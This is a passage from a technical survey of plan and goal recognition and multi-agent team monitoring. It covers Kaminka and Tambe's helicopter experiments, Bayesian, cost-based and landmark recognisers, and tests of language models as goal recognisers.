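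Even when the set is complete, the observer may not know which hypothesis in it is correct. In another of Kaminka and Tambe's tests, the scout had found the enemy and switched to J, but its message was lost and both attackers stayed on the ground under W. The scout's set of hypotheses for each attacker was {W, H}. It had no reason to prefer either plan and chose H at random, which was wrong. It still detected the disagreement, because both W and H differ from J, but it failed to diagnose the cause, because that required knowing which plan the attackers were following.

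A monitor can also be useful without complete sets. Kaminka and colleagues ran a failure-detection system on RESCteam's single interpretations in 16 trials based on the way-point scenario. Fourteen of the trials contained a failure, and the system resolved 11 of them. However, an incomplete monitor offers no assurance, before a run, about which kinds of error it can make.

### A monitor that rules nothing out

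Suppose an observer answers {F, W, H, J} for every helicopter at every moment. The monitoring is complete because the true plan is always in the set, but the observer can do this without looking at the helicopters. For three helicopters, it has 4³ = 64 combinations to consider, while an outside observer that uses RESL has 2³ = 8.

The larger sets also make it impossible to prove a disagreement. The observer could detect the way-point failure because the two attackers' sets had no plan in common. If an observer always returns the whole library, any two agents' sets share all four plans, whatever the agents do.

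Adding plans to a complete set leaves it complete, so a designer worried about losing the true plan can always make the sets larger. But each addition may remove a distinction that the monitor needs. Knowing that monitoring is complete is therefore of little use without also knowing what the sets exclude.

The number of plans in a set is only a rough guide to how useful the set is. Every set in the helicopter table has two members, but they help distinguish different plans. An attacker's set is {F, J} under F and {W, H} under W, so watching an attacker separates F from W. Watching the scout does not, because its set is {F, W} under both. The scout does separate W from H, since its sets for those plans are {F, W} and {H, J}, while an attacker's sets for them are identical. Whether watching an agent separates two plans depends on whether its sets for those plans overlap, and the later results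 on whom to watch in a team build on this property.

### The same assumption in other kinds of recognition

The assumption of a closed library goes back to Kautz and Allen (1986), in *Generalized Plan Recognition*. Kautz's 1991 chapter divides it into three assumptions, which a small cookbook can illustrate:

- *Exhaustiveness*: the kinds of action in the library are the only kinds there are. If the cook is making a sauce, and it is neither Alfredo sauce nor pesto, it must be marinara.
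- *Disjointness*: two kinds of action do not overlap unless the library contains something that belongs to both. A cook making a pasta dish is not making a meat dish, but this would no longer follow if somebody added meat ravioli to the cookbook.
- *Component use*: every step belongs to one of the plans that contain it. In this cookbook only pasta dishes involve boiling, so a cook who boils water is making pasta.

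If these assumptions are true, the observer can deduce a list of possible plans that is certain to include the right one. Otherwise, the observer still deduces a list, but the right plan may be missing from it. For example, if making pasta is the only reason the observer knows for boiling water, the third assumption leads it to conclude that a cook boiling water for tea is making pasta.

Kautz's preference for as few separate plans as possible can exclude the true explanation even when the plan library is complete, which in monitoring terms is a failure of pruning. For example, an observer with this preference who sees a cook make spaghetti and marinara sauce concludes that the dish is spaghetti marinara. But the cook might be making spaghetti with pesto and chicken with marinara. Both recipes are in the library, but the observer rejects this explanation because it requires two plans instead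 of one.

Kautz accepted the closed library because a recogniser that could build new plans by linking the effects of one action to the preconditions of another would have infinitely many plans to search. His theory also covers only agents that carry out correct plans. Team monitoring keeps the closed library but applies it to agents that make mistakes, so it depends more on the observer's model of how each plan looks when something goes wrong.

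Instead of a complete plan library, a goal recogniser that uses a planner needs a list of candidate goals that includes the true one. A test designer can guarantee this by choosing the agent's goal from the list, but in monitoring the true goal may not be on it. If it is not, a recogniser that divides a total probability of 1 among the candidates will still do so, and may give a wrong goal a high probability.

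For recognisers based on probability, the requirement can be read off Bayes' rule:

Pr(plan | behaviour) = Pr(behaviour | plan) × Pr(plan) / Pr(behaviour).

The true plan's posterior probability is zero if the observer gives the plan a prior of zero, which has the same effect as leaving it out of the library, or considers the observed behaviour impossible under that plan, which corresponds to a mistake in the observation model. Kautz noted that Bayesian analysis makes an assumption parallel to completeness, because it implicitly treats its hypotheses as disjoint and exhaustive.

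Suppose an observer has never known headquarters to order a halt, so it assigns prior probabilities of 0.5 to F, 0.3 to W, 0.2 to J and 0 to H. For simplicity, it assumes the whole team shares one plan. Headquarters then orders a halt. When the observer sees the attackers land, it becomes certain of W. When it sees the scout land too, no plan with positive probability fits, and the formula requires division by zero. If the observer had instead given H a probability of 0.01 and W 0.29, the attackers' landing would have raised H to about 0.03, and the scout's landing would have raised it to 1.

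*Automatic Generation of Plan Libraries for Plan Recognition Performance Evaluation* says that symbolic methods can predict accurately if the plan library is complete, and that probabilistic methods can if the probabilities are correct. Correct probabilities largely require a complete library too, because a missing plan in effect has a probability of zero, which is wrong for any plan an agent may follow.

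A designer can keep every plan in the library above zero probability by giving each one a nonzero prior and allowing for a little noise in every observation. No listed plan then leaves the set, so the observer is complete for all of them, but only in the way that a monitor that always returns the whole library is complete. Observations change only the plans' relative probabilities. If the observer drops the least likely plans to save computing time, it can again lose the true one.

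## Ranking the plans that match

For a flying scout, RESL returns {F, W} without indicating which plan is more likely. This is enough for a monitor that only checks whether two agents' sets overlap. A monitor that has to explain a failure, or decide whether to interrupt the mission, needs to rank the plans. Kaminka and Tambe rank combinations of plans across a team by how much the team members agree. The methods below mostly rank a single agent's plans or goals.

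Several plans often fit the same observations. *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring* (Pynadath and Wellman, 2013; first presented in 1995) borrows Charniak and Goldman's example of Jack, who packed a bag and went to the airport. He may be taking a trip or planning to bomb an aircraft. Both explanations fit and involve a single plan, so Kautz's preference for the fewest plans does not favor either. Most people would think only of the trip, because far more people travel than plant bombs.

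### Prior probability and evidence

*A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) separated constructing candidate plans from choosing among them, and used probability theory to choose. Its program built a Bayesian network, a graph in which each uncertain statement has a probability that depends on the statements linked to it. The program then looked for the most probable plans.

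Avrahami-Zilberbrand illustrates their 1993 version with a two-sentence story in which Jack goes to the liquor store and then points a gun at the owner. The network has nodes for the candidate plans (shopping and robbery), for the observed actions, and for the role each action would play in each plan. Shopping is more probable after the first sentence because it is far more common, but robbery becomes more probable after the second because pointing a gun is not part of shopping.

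By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each plan's prior by its *likelihood*, the probability of the observations under that plan, and divides by the sum of these products over all the plans. Suppose an observer uses the time since take-off to set a prior of 0.8 that the scout is still in F (fly the route) and 0.2 that it is in W (wait at the point). The observer sees the scout flying, and then sees that the scout has passed the way-point. The observer gives this second observation a probability of 0.9 under W but 0.1 under F, because a scout still in F would have passed the way-point only if it had failed to detect it.

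| | F | W |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of flying | 1 | 1 |
| After seeing the scout fly | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of being past the way-point | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| After seeing its position | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Seeing the scout fly changes nothing, because it flies under both plans, but its position reverses their ranking. If the prior for F had been 0.95, the same evidence would have left F ahead, at 0.68, so the priors matter a great deal when the evidence is weak. Under the original priors, an observer that kept only the leading plan, W, would be wrong in nearly a third of cases with this evidence, when the scout has missed the way-point.

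### Taking the situation into account

A fixed prior gives each plan the same probability on every trip to the airport. Pynadath and Wellman argued that a recogniser should also use evidence about which plan the agent had reason to choose. They modelled the agent's beliefs, its preferences and the actions it knows it can take. If Jack belongs to a terrorist organisation, a bombing is more probable even before he acts. A diplomat on a flight could make it a more attractive target only if Jack believes the diplomat is on board, and a false belief would have the same effect on his plan.

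In their main example, an observer tries to work out what a driver on a three-lane highway is about to do. A slow car in front makes overtaking more likely, so the observer's network includes the positions of nearby cars as well as the driver's own movements.

Pynadath and Wellman's *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (2013), first presented in 2000, expresses this idea more compactly. A grammar of plans consists of rules that replace a plan with a sequence of sub-plans or actions. For example, "drive" can become "pass, then drive", and "pass" can become "move left, then move right". Each rule has a fixed probability in an ordinary probabilistic grammar, but in a state-dependent grammar its probability is a function *p*(*q*) of the current state *q*, which covers both the road and the driver's preferences. In every state, the probabilities of the rules for one plan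 add up to 1. The model also needs a probability for each starting state, and for each next state given the current state and action.

Suppose a driver behind a slow car starts to overtake on the left with probability 0.4, and simply changes to the left lane with probability 0.1. Both plans begin with the same movement. When the observer sees this movement, the probability of overtaking is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. On a clear road, the two probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.08, and the probability of overtaking after the same movement would be 0.2.

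The full traffic grammar had 14 plans, 7 actions, 40 rules and 15 features of the state. Only three features were hidden from the observer: the driver's preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. Pynadath and Wellman kept this number small because hidden features add most to the computation. The grammar lists the parts of each plan in a fixed order, so a plan whose parts can come in any order needs a separate rule for each order. A cake with four ingredients, added in any order, would need 24 rules.

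### Using costs in place of a library

All of these methods need a stored set of plans and a source for the probabilities. A planner can generate the plans instead, and the cost of each plan can help estimate that plan's probability.

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) starts with a strict test, which keeps a candidate goal only if at least one lowest-cost plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. In one example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The lowest-cost plan for each word has a cost of 14. Requiring the plan to include the three observed moves raises the cost for "year" and "yeast" but not for "tray", so only "tray" remains.

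This test filters the goals without ranking them, and it assumes that the agent never wastes effort. A single unnecessary step can eliminate every candidate, including the true goal.

Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) replaced the test with a comparison of two costs for each goal *G*. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observations *O*, and the other is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not:

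Δ(G) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ(G)))

The constant β is positive and sets how strongly the agent prefers plans that take less effort. If the observed actions save the agent effort in reaching *G*, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half; if they add effort, the likelihood is below one half. As before, multiplying each goal's likelihood by its prior and dividing by the total over all goals gives the goal's probability.

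Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent on a grid that moves up, down or sideways at a cost of 1 per step. Its possible goals are L, M and R, all above it, with M directly overhead. For a worked case, put M four rows up, and L and R four rows up and two columns to either side. The agent's first step is upwards. A route to M that avoids this step has to go one column sideways, four rows up and one column back. With β = 1 and equal priors, the results are:

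| Goal | Cost with the step | Cost without it | Δ | P(O \| G) | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| L | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The 2009 test would keep all three goals, because the upward step lies on an optimal route to each. The cost difference ranks M first, because an agent heading for M had a stronger reason to go up.

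The new method also works when the agent is inefficient. In another example, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. Its path is not optimal for any of them, so the strict test would reject all six. After six steps, the plan cost for goal A is about 11.2 with the observed path and 8.1 without it, so Δ is about 3.2. For goal C, Δ is 0.8. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so C ranks well above A. The agent's true goal, E, ranks first only near the end of the path.

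The formula uses only the lowest-cost plan of each kind and ignores how many plans there are. On the small grid there are 15 shortest routes to L, of which 10 begin with a step up. If the agent chose among them at random, the likelihood of that step would be 2/3, but the formula gives 1/2. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation and consider it reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and there are few ties.

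A recogniser that uses this method solves two planning problems for every goal. In a test with 20 candidate words, an optimal planner always placed the true word first or in a tie for first. An average of six words shared first place with 10% of the actions observed, and about two did with half observed. But each recognition problem took between 20 and 35 minutes. A faster planner that accepted the first plan it found took under a minute. It never placed the true word first with 10% of the actions observed, but did so 73% of the time with all of them. No efficient general method is known for the exact calculation. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) classes the task of finding the goals with the smallest cost difference as PSPACE-complete, which is as hard as planning itself.

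Researchers have therefore tried simpler formulas. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes one by Masters and Sardiña that uses only the first and last observations, and one by Vered, Kaminka and Biham that divides the cost of the lowest-cost plan for a goal by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observations. According to *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, this ratio ranked goals much as the cost difference did in experiments. The rankings can still differ, since on the small grid the ratio is 1 for all three goals and so would not put M first.

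### Counting landmarks

A recogniser can avoid most of the planning by looking for *landmarks*, actions that an agent must carry out to reach a goal whatever plan it follows. The score of a goal is the fraction of its landmarks that the observer has seen:

score(G, O) = landmarks of G seen in O / all landmarks of G

Suppose making tea has three landmarks (boil water, add a tea bag, pour) and making soup has four (boil water, chop an onion, add stock, simmer). When a cook boils water, tea scores 1/3 and soup 1/4. When the cook then chops an onion, soup's score rises to 2/4, above tea's 1/3.

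Boiling water was necessary for both tea and soup, so tea scored higher at first only because it has fewer landmarks. The score also ignores any action that is not a landmark, so an hour spent on something irrelevant to soup would not lower soup's score. These scores are not probabilities, but *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) extends the method into a probabilistic model and infers each goal's prior from the agent's preferences.

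Counting landmarks is fast, but finding all of them can be as hard as planning. Good approximations take much less time, and the recogniser has to find the landmarks only once for each problem. In tests reported in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, a landmark recogniser took between 2 and 5 seconds on average. Given all the agent's actions, it ranked the true goal first or tied for first in 98.8% of problems. Given 10% of the actions, it did so in only 44.8%. It returned an average of 1.3 goals. An observer that kept only the top-ranked goals would therefore usually have discarded the true goal early on.

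### Probabilities for hierarchical plans

Landmark and cost methods usually treat a plan as a flat list of actions, but a monitor's plan library is often a tree. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) combines the tree with a planner and probabilities. It uses *hierarchical task networks*, in which a task such as making soup breaks down into smaller tasks, and each basic action has preconditions and effects. PHATT had already assigned probabilities to hierarchical plans, but it took the plans from a library and did not model the preconditions and effects of actions.

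An earlier recogniser for these networks, by Höller and colleagues, looked for the cheapest plan that contained the observations and returned its goal. This favours goals that are cheap anyway. Suppose goal 1 has a plan that costs 4 and another that costs 6, and goal 2 has a single plan that costs 8. The observations fit the plans that cost 6 and 8. The earlier recogniser chooses goal 1. But an agent pursuing goal 1 would have had to pass up its cheaper plan, while an agent pursuing goal 2 did exactly what one would expect. Zhang and colleagues compare each goal's best matching plan with its best plan overall:

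P(observations | goal) ≈ P(best matching plan, observations) / P(best plan overall)

In the simpler of the two tested versions, the probability falls exponentially with cost. Goal 1 gets a weight of e^−(6 − 4) ≈ 0.14 and goal 2 gets e^0 = 1. With equal priors, normalizing these weights gives goal 2 a probability of 0.88.

The fuller version describes in three stages how a goal leads to observations:

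1. The agent breaks the goal down into basic actions, and is more likely to choose cheaper ways of doing so.
2. It puts the actions in order, choosing at random among those it could perform next.
3. It carries out some part of the plan, and the observer sees some or all of the actions in that part.

The observer does not know how much of the plan the agent has completed, so the third stage spreads the probability evenly over every possible amount. A four-action plan has five possibilities, from no actions to all four, so each gets 1/5, while each of the ten possibilities for a nine-action plan gets 1/10. If the observer has seen every action so far and they fit the start of both plans, this stage favours the shorter plan by two to one.

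The main test used a simulated kitchen with more than 1,000 possible combinations of dishes. Because ranking them all would have taken too long, the planner first produced a shortlist of up to five goals. The figures are percentages of cases in which the observer saw every action up to the stated point:

| Share of the plan seen | True goal on the shortlist | Three-stage model's first choice correct | Earlier recogniser correct |
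|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 72.9 | 44.0 | 32.6 |
| 60% | 99.8 | 75.5 | 80.9 |
| 80% | 100.0 | 80.3 | 91.5 |

The three-stage model did better early on and worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to their test data, in which the simulated cooks always followed optimal plans, as the earlier recogniser assumes. The simpler version of their method makes a similar assumption, and its first choices were almost exactly as accurate as the earlier recogniser's. More seriously, with 20% of the plan seen, the shortlist left out the true goal in more than three-quarters of cases, and ranking could not correct these omissions.

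A shortlist, however, lets the observer keep more than one answer. After the observer had seen 60% of the plan, the true goal was among the three-stage model's top three in 97.4% of cases. The computation took about 24 seconds per problem, compared with 5 for the earlier recogniser. On Monroe, a standard set of test problems, the true goal was in the top three 65% of the time when the observer had seen 10% of the plan, while the earlier recogniser was right 30% of the time. This comparison favours the three-stage model, which was allowed three guesses while the earlier recogniser was allowed one. Both reached 100% once the observer had seen 30% of the plan.

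Zhang and colleagues also wanted to allow for actions that have nothing to do with the goal. In theory, such an action makes the goal less likely without ruling it out. They could not test this fully because they had no planner that could insert unrelated actions into a plan. They did show that the earlier recogniser handled such actions badly. When they added milk to a second pot during the preparation of spaghetti carbonara, the recogniser inferred that the cook was making both carbonara and vanilla pudding. When they added spaghetti to a third pot, it found no explanation.

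### Language models as recognisers

A language model already has some knowledge of what people do and why, so it might rank goals without a plan library, a planner or special training. In May 2026, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tested this idea on four models. Each prompt contained a formal description of the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. The model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, then name the highest-scoring goal or goals and explain its reasoning.

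The problems came from four domains:

- Blocks World, with about 20 candidate goals per problem
- Campus, which has two candidate goals and short plans
- Driverlog, a delivery task with drivers and trucks and about seven candidates
- Dock-Worker Robots, which has about seven candidates and plans averaging 52 actions

The researchers gave the models 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the agent's actions, and compared them with the landmark recogniser. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model named. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all four domains, and the average number of goals named:

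| Recogniser | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Goals named (at 10%, at 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 | 4.9, 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 | 4.6, 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 | 4.1, 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 | 0.1, 0.3 |

A model that relied only on prior expectation would be about as accurate after seeing a few actions as after seeing all of them. The researchers interpret GPT-4o's results this way because its accuracy was almost the same in both cases. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 were substantially more accurate after seeing all the actions, which suggests that they used the additional evidence.

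These results depend partly on how many goals each system named. GPT-OSS-20B beat the landmark recogniser at 10% partly by naming almost four times as many goals. If the credit for each answer is divided by the number of goals named, the landmark recogniser led by 39% to 28%. GPT-5.4 improved between 10% and 30% by this stricter measure. Its apparent decline came as it cut its list from 4.6 goals to 2.0.

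GPT-4o also made some use of evidence in Blocks World. Given 10% of the actions, it named about five of the 20 goals, and these included the correct one 44% of the time, compared with about 26% for random lists of the same length. Given all the actions, it named two goals and was right 41% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. In Dock-Worker Robots, it did no better than chance even with the complete plan, naming about two of seven goals and being right 25% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B was right 93% of the time on the same problems, equal to the landmark recogniser.

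The prompt may have contributed to the difference, because it asked for the scores before the explanation. A model that did not reason before answering therefore had to give its scores without working through the problem first. GPT-OSS-20B generated roughly ten times as much text per problem as GPT-4o, probably because it did much more working before it gave its scores. A large amount of working was not sufficient, since Qwen 3.5-9B generated even more text but often returned an empty or badly formatted answer. Its figures are therefore a poor measure of how well it could weigh evidence.

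The explanations contained several kinds of error. GPT-4o sometimes identified a block as important and then gave scores that didn't reflect it, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes treated a half-finished arrangement of blocks as the final one. The prompt did not mention that actions might be missing from the middle of the sequence. When GPT-OSS-20B flagged an observed action as seemingly impossible, it disregarded the problem in one case and gave every goal the same score in another.

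The study did not repeat the tests with disguised names for the objects and actions, which would have shown more directly how much the models depended on familiar vocabulary. It also did not try asking the models for their reasoning first.

### Ranking by what is at stake

The plan an observer should worry about most may not be the most probable one. Avrahami-Zilberbrand changed the story of Jack in the liquor store so that Jack only has a gun in his pocket. With the probabilities chosen for the example, shopping has a probability of 0.89 and robbery 0.022, so a recogniser that reports only the most likely plan would return shopping. If a robbery would cost the owner 100 and shopping would cost nothing, the expected cost of robbery is 0.022 × 100 = 2.2, and robbery ranks first by expected cost.

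Avrahami-Zilberbrand called this *utility-based plan recognition*. The observer ranks each current hypothesis X by

Σ P(W) × P(X | W) × U(X | W),

where W runs over the hypotheses for the previous observation and U is the cost to the observer if the agent moves from W to X. An opportunity for the observer counts as a negative cost.

Suppose a camera follows a passenger through an airport but cannot show whether the passenger has a suitcase. The passenger stops and bends down. The observer gives equal probability to a passenger with a suitcase, who might now put it down, and one without, who might now pick one up. Someone with a suitcase puts it down at this point with probability 0.2, and someone without picks one up with probability 0.3. An abandoned suitcase could be dangerous, so the observer gives putting one down a cost of 10:

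| | Puts a suitcase down | Picks a suitcase up |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Probability after dividing by the total | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Cost | 10 | 0 |
| Expected cost | 4 | 0 |

By probability, the passenger has picked up a suitcase. By expected cost, the hypothesis that the passenger has put one down comes first.

RESC handled danger more crudely, by assuming the worst when it had to choose quickly. Avrahami-Zilberbrand compares this with the utility-based method for a cowardly opponent, who attacks with probability 0.3 and runs away with probability 0.7. If the pilot loses 10 when the opponent attacks and nothing when it runs away, attacking ranks first, with an expected loss of 3. If the pilot loses 10 in either case, running away ranks first, with an expected loss of 7 compared with 3 for attacking. RESC would assume an attack in both cases.

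An observer who ranks plans by expected cost also needs a rule for when to act. If all the harmless plans have zero cost, any dangerous plan with a probability above zero ranks above them, so the shop owner would rank robbery first for every customer. Avrahami-Zilberbrand's system therefore reports suspicious behaviour only when the expected cost of the leading hypothesis reaches a threshold, and somebody has to choose both that threshold and the costs.

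The system first uses SBR to remove plans that do not fit the observations, then calculates costs only for the rest. For a library of *N* plans and *D* levels, with *T* observations, the work grows at worst in proportion to *N* × *D* × *T*, compared with *N*² × *T* for a simple version of the calculation. The trade-off is that the faster method cannot follow an agent that switches between several plans, nor can it adjust the costs to the context, such as whether Jack is in a liquor store or a jeweller's.

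Costs can also build up over time. In a simulation of drivers on a two-lane road, each lane change added a cost of 10, and one observation in ten had the wrong lane. A single change is normal, but a zigzagging driver's total rises quickly. Avrahami-Zilberbrand generated 100 sequences of 20 observations for a zigzagging driver and 100 for a safe one. With a threshold of 50, the system flagged every zigzagging sequence and 1% of the safe ones, though Avrahami-Zilberbrand chose that threshold after seeing the error rates for the same 200 sequences.

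## Detecting disagreement in a team from uncertain hypotheses

Even a well-ranked list of plans for each agent does not show whether the agents are all following the same plan. A monitor has to combine its hypotheses across the team, and only some combinations imply a failure. Kaminka and Tambe chose among the combinations with a simple rule that needs no probabilities, and they proved which errors the rule can produce.

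### Combining the sets

When all three helicopters have detected the way-point and switched to W (wait at the point), an outside observer holds {F, W} for the scout and {W, H} for each attacker, where F is flying the route and H is an ordered halt. A *team hypothesis* takes one plan from each set, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. The table lists them with the scout's plan first:

| Team hypotheses | Different plans | Coherence |
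|---|---|---|
| W,W,W | 1 | 3 |
| W,W,H; W,H,W; W,H,H; F,W,W; F,H,H | 2 | 1.5 |
| F,W,H; F,H,W | 3 | 1 |

Only W,W,W implies that nothing is wrong. The other seven imply a disagreement, although they are based on the same observations. If the monitor is the first attacker, it knows that its own plan is W, which leaves four hypotheses: W,W,W; W,W,H; F,W,W; and F,W,H. Three of these imply a disagreement.

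The *coherence* of a team hypothesis is the number of agents divided by the number of different plans it assigns to them. It ranges from 1, when every agent has a different plan, to the size of the team, when they all share one. It does not depend on how many agents have each plan. In a team of ten with two plans, coherence is 10/2 = 5 whether the agents split nine to one or five to five.

The monitor compares only *team plans*, which the designer has marked as plans the members should start and stop together. F, W, H and J (join the scout) are team plans. The monitor starts at the top of the plan tree, where all three pilots are executing the mission, and works down until it finds a difference or reaches plans that agents choose individually. Under W, the scout flies forward while the attackers sit on the ground, but these are individual ways of carrying out W, so the monitor does not count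 them as a disagreement.

Kaminka and Tambe considered choosing either the team hypothesis with the highest coherence (the *optimistic* choice) or the one with the lowest (the *pessimistic* choice). The monitor breaks ties at random and raises an alarm if the chosen hypothesis contains more than one plan. The case for optimism is that the agents are trying to work together, so they should agree more often than they disagree. Diagnosis programs for machines often use a similar assumption when they select the explanation with the fewest faults.

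### What each choice guarantees

Theorem 1 says that the optimistic choice is *sound*, meaning that it never causes a false alarm, under two conditions:

- The team is *simple*, meaning that its plan library contains no team plans that different sub-teams should carry out separately.
- The monitor's set for every member is complete, so it always contains that member's true plan.

The proof starts from a team with no failure. Because the team is simple, all its members are following the same plan, P. Because the sets are complete, each contains P, so P,P,…,P is among the team hypotheses. Its coherence equals the number of agents, the highest value possible. Only hypotheses that assign every agent the same plan have that coherence, so an optimistic monitor chooses one of them and raises no alarm. If it does raise an alarm, the team must therefore be in disagreement.

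Under the same two conditions, the pessimistic choice is *complete* (Theorem 2), meaning that it misses no disagreement. If two members are following different plans, the true combination contains at least two plans and is among the team hypotheses. The pessimistic monitor chooses this combination or one whose coherence is at least as low. Its choice therefore also contains at least two plans, and it raises the alarm.

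A team hypothesis with a single plan exists exactly when some plan is in every agent's set. The optimistic monitor therefore raises an alarm exactly when no plan is common to all the sets. The pessimistic monitor raises an alarm unless every set consists of the same single plan.

If each agent in a team of 20 has a set of two plans, there are more than a million team hypotheses, but the monitor can apply either test by going through the 20 sets. It must consider the sets together, not just in pairs. If three agents have the sets {F, W}, {W, H} and {H, F}, any two could agree, but the three cannot all agree because no plan is in every set.

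### Why one rule cannot do both

No deterministic rule based on coherence alone can be both sound and complete (Theorem 3). The proof needs only a monitor and one other agent whose behaviour is the same under two plans.

In the helicopter example, both attackers have missed the way-point and are still following F. One of them is the monitor, and it sees the scout flying ahead. If the scout has also missed the way-point, all three are following F and there is no disagreement. If the scout has detected the way-point, it is following W and there is a disagreement. The monitor has the same sets of matching hypotheses in both cases, with {F, W} for the scout. A deterministic rule therefore gives the same answer in both, so it must either raise a false alarm in the first case or miss the failure in the second.

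This argument does not depend on how the rule uses coherence. Kaminka and Tambe's earlier paper on the same experiments, *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, stated the result for any rule that uses no outside knowledge. Choosing at random does not help either. If the monitor raises an alarm with probability *p* whenever it has these sets, it gives a false alarm with probability *p* in the first case and misses the failure with probability 1 − *p* in the second.

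The monitor therefore needs more information. It could ask the scout, or it could use the scout's position, since a pilot that has passed the way-point has probably detected it. It could also rely on the scout to do some of the monitoring, because the scout knows its own plan.

### The way-point and radio experiments

Kaminka and Tambe tested both choices on every combination of pilots that could miss the way-point. There are eight cases, and the pilots disagree in six of them. One attacker monitored the other two helicopters. In the table, the scout's plan comes first, the monitoring attacker's second and the other attacker's third:

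| Case | True plans | Disagreement? | Optimistic choice | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W,W,W | no | W,W,W | F,W,H (false alarm) |
| 2 | W,F,W | yes | F,F,W | W,F,H |
| 3 | W,W,F | yes | W,W,F | F,W,F |
| 4 | W,F,F | yes | F,F,F (missed) | W,F,F |
| 5 | F,W,W | yes | W,W,W (missed) | F,W,H |
| 6 | F,F,W | yes | F,F,W | W,F,H |
| 7 | F,W,F | yes | F,W,F | F,W,F |
| 8 | F,F,F | no | F,F,F | W,F,F (false alarm) |

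With the optimistic choice, the monitoring attacker detected four of the six disagreements and raised no false alarms. It detected the disagreement in case 2 even though it was wrong about what the scout was doing, because the other attacker had landed while the monitor was still following F.

With the pessimistic choice, the attacker detected all six disagreements but also raised two false alarms, so it raised an alarm in every case. This was unavoidable because it always had two hypotheses for the scout, so its sets could never all consist of the same single plan.

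Both failures the optimistic choice missed come from the ambiguity that Theorem 3 relies on. To the attacker, case 5 looks the same as case 1, and case 4 looks the same as case 8.

Kaminka and Tambe also combined the two choices. A disagreement is certain if the optimistic choice implies one, and ruled out if the pessimistic choice implies none. When the two choices give different results, the monitor has to check, for example by sending a message. In the experiment, both choices indicated a failure in cases 2, 3, 6 and 7, which left four cases to verify. A monitor that used only the pessimistic choice would have had to verify all eight.

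The work is halved only if each case is counted once, regardless of how often it occurs. Case 1, in which everything goes well, is presumably the most common, and it is one of the four that need checking. An attacker can never rule out a disagreement with the scout by watching the scout, so even a trouble-free mission would need constant verification. The combined method is more useful for a monitor that can often narrow its teammates' sets to a single plan.

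In the radio experiment, the scout was the monitor. In four of the five cases, it found the enemy, switched to J and called the two attackers. Both attackers heard the message in one of these cases, one attacker missed it in two, and both missed it in the fourth. In the fifth case, the scout never found the enemy. With the optimistic choice, the scout detected the disagreement in all three cases where an attacker missed the message, and it raised no false alarms. An attacker flies under J and stays on the ground under W, so the scout could tell whether each attacker had also switched to J.

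Kaminka and Tambe report that either attacker would also have detected every disagreement in these cases. An outside observer would not have detected the disagreement when both attackers missed the message. All three helicopters had stopped moving forward, which gives {H, J} for the scout and {W, H} for each attacker. The three sets share H, so an optimistic outsider would have concluded that headquarters had ordered a halt. The scout could rule this out because it knew it was following J.

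### Failing while in agreement

A team can agree on its plan and still fail at its task. In the radio case where the scout never finds the enemy, all three pilots keep following W, and the scout may search indefinitely. In case 8 of the way-point experiment, all three sensors have failed and the helicopters fly on together past where they should have stopped. Neither case is a disagreement, so even a monitor that works perfectly will report nothing. Detecting such failures requires a separate check on whether the team is making progress.

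Comparing team plans also misses failures in how an agent carries out a shared plan. In another ModSAF run, all three pilots had selected the same team plan, but one failed to process its mission statement correctly and hovered over the base while the other two left. The hovering pilot detected the problem by comparing how it was flying with how a teammate in the same role was flying. Kaminka and Tambe treat such differences only as possible failures, because designers must decide for each application how similar two agents' behaviour should be.

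Some disagreements are harmless. Team members rarely change plans at the same moment, so they often disagree briefly until the last one has switched. A sound monitor may report such a disagreement, because soundness guarantees only that the members' plans differ, not that the difference will last or do any damage.

### When a set omits the true plan

Both guarantees can fail if a single set is incomplete. Suppose again that all three helicopters are correctly following W, so the observer should hold {F, W} for the scout and {W, H} for each attacker. If the observer drops W from the second attacker's set, leaving {H}, the three sets no longer share a plan, and the optimistic monitor raises a false alarm.

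Suppose the scout and the first attacker have reported by radio that they are following W. The second attacker has landed because it mistakenly believes that headquarters ordered a halt. The complete sets are {W}, {W} and {W, H}, so the pessimistic monitor chooses W,W,H and correctly raises an alarm. If the plan library does not contain H, the third set is also {W}, and the monitor misses the disagreement.

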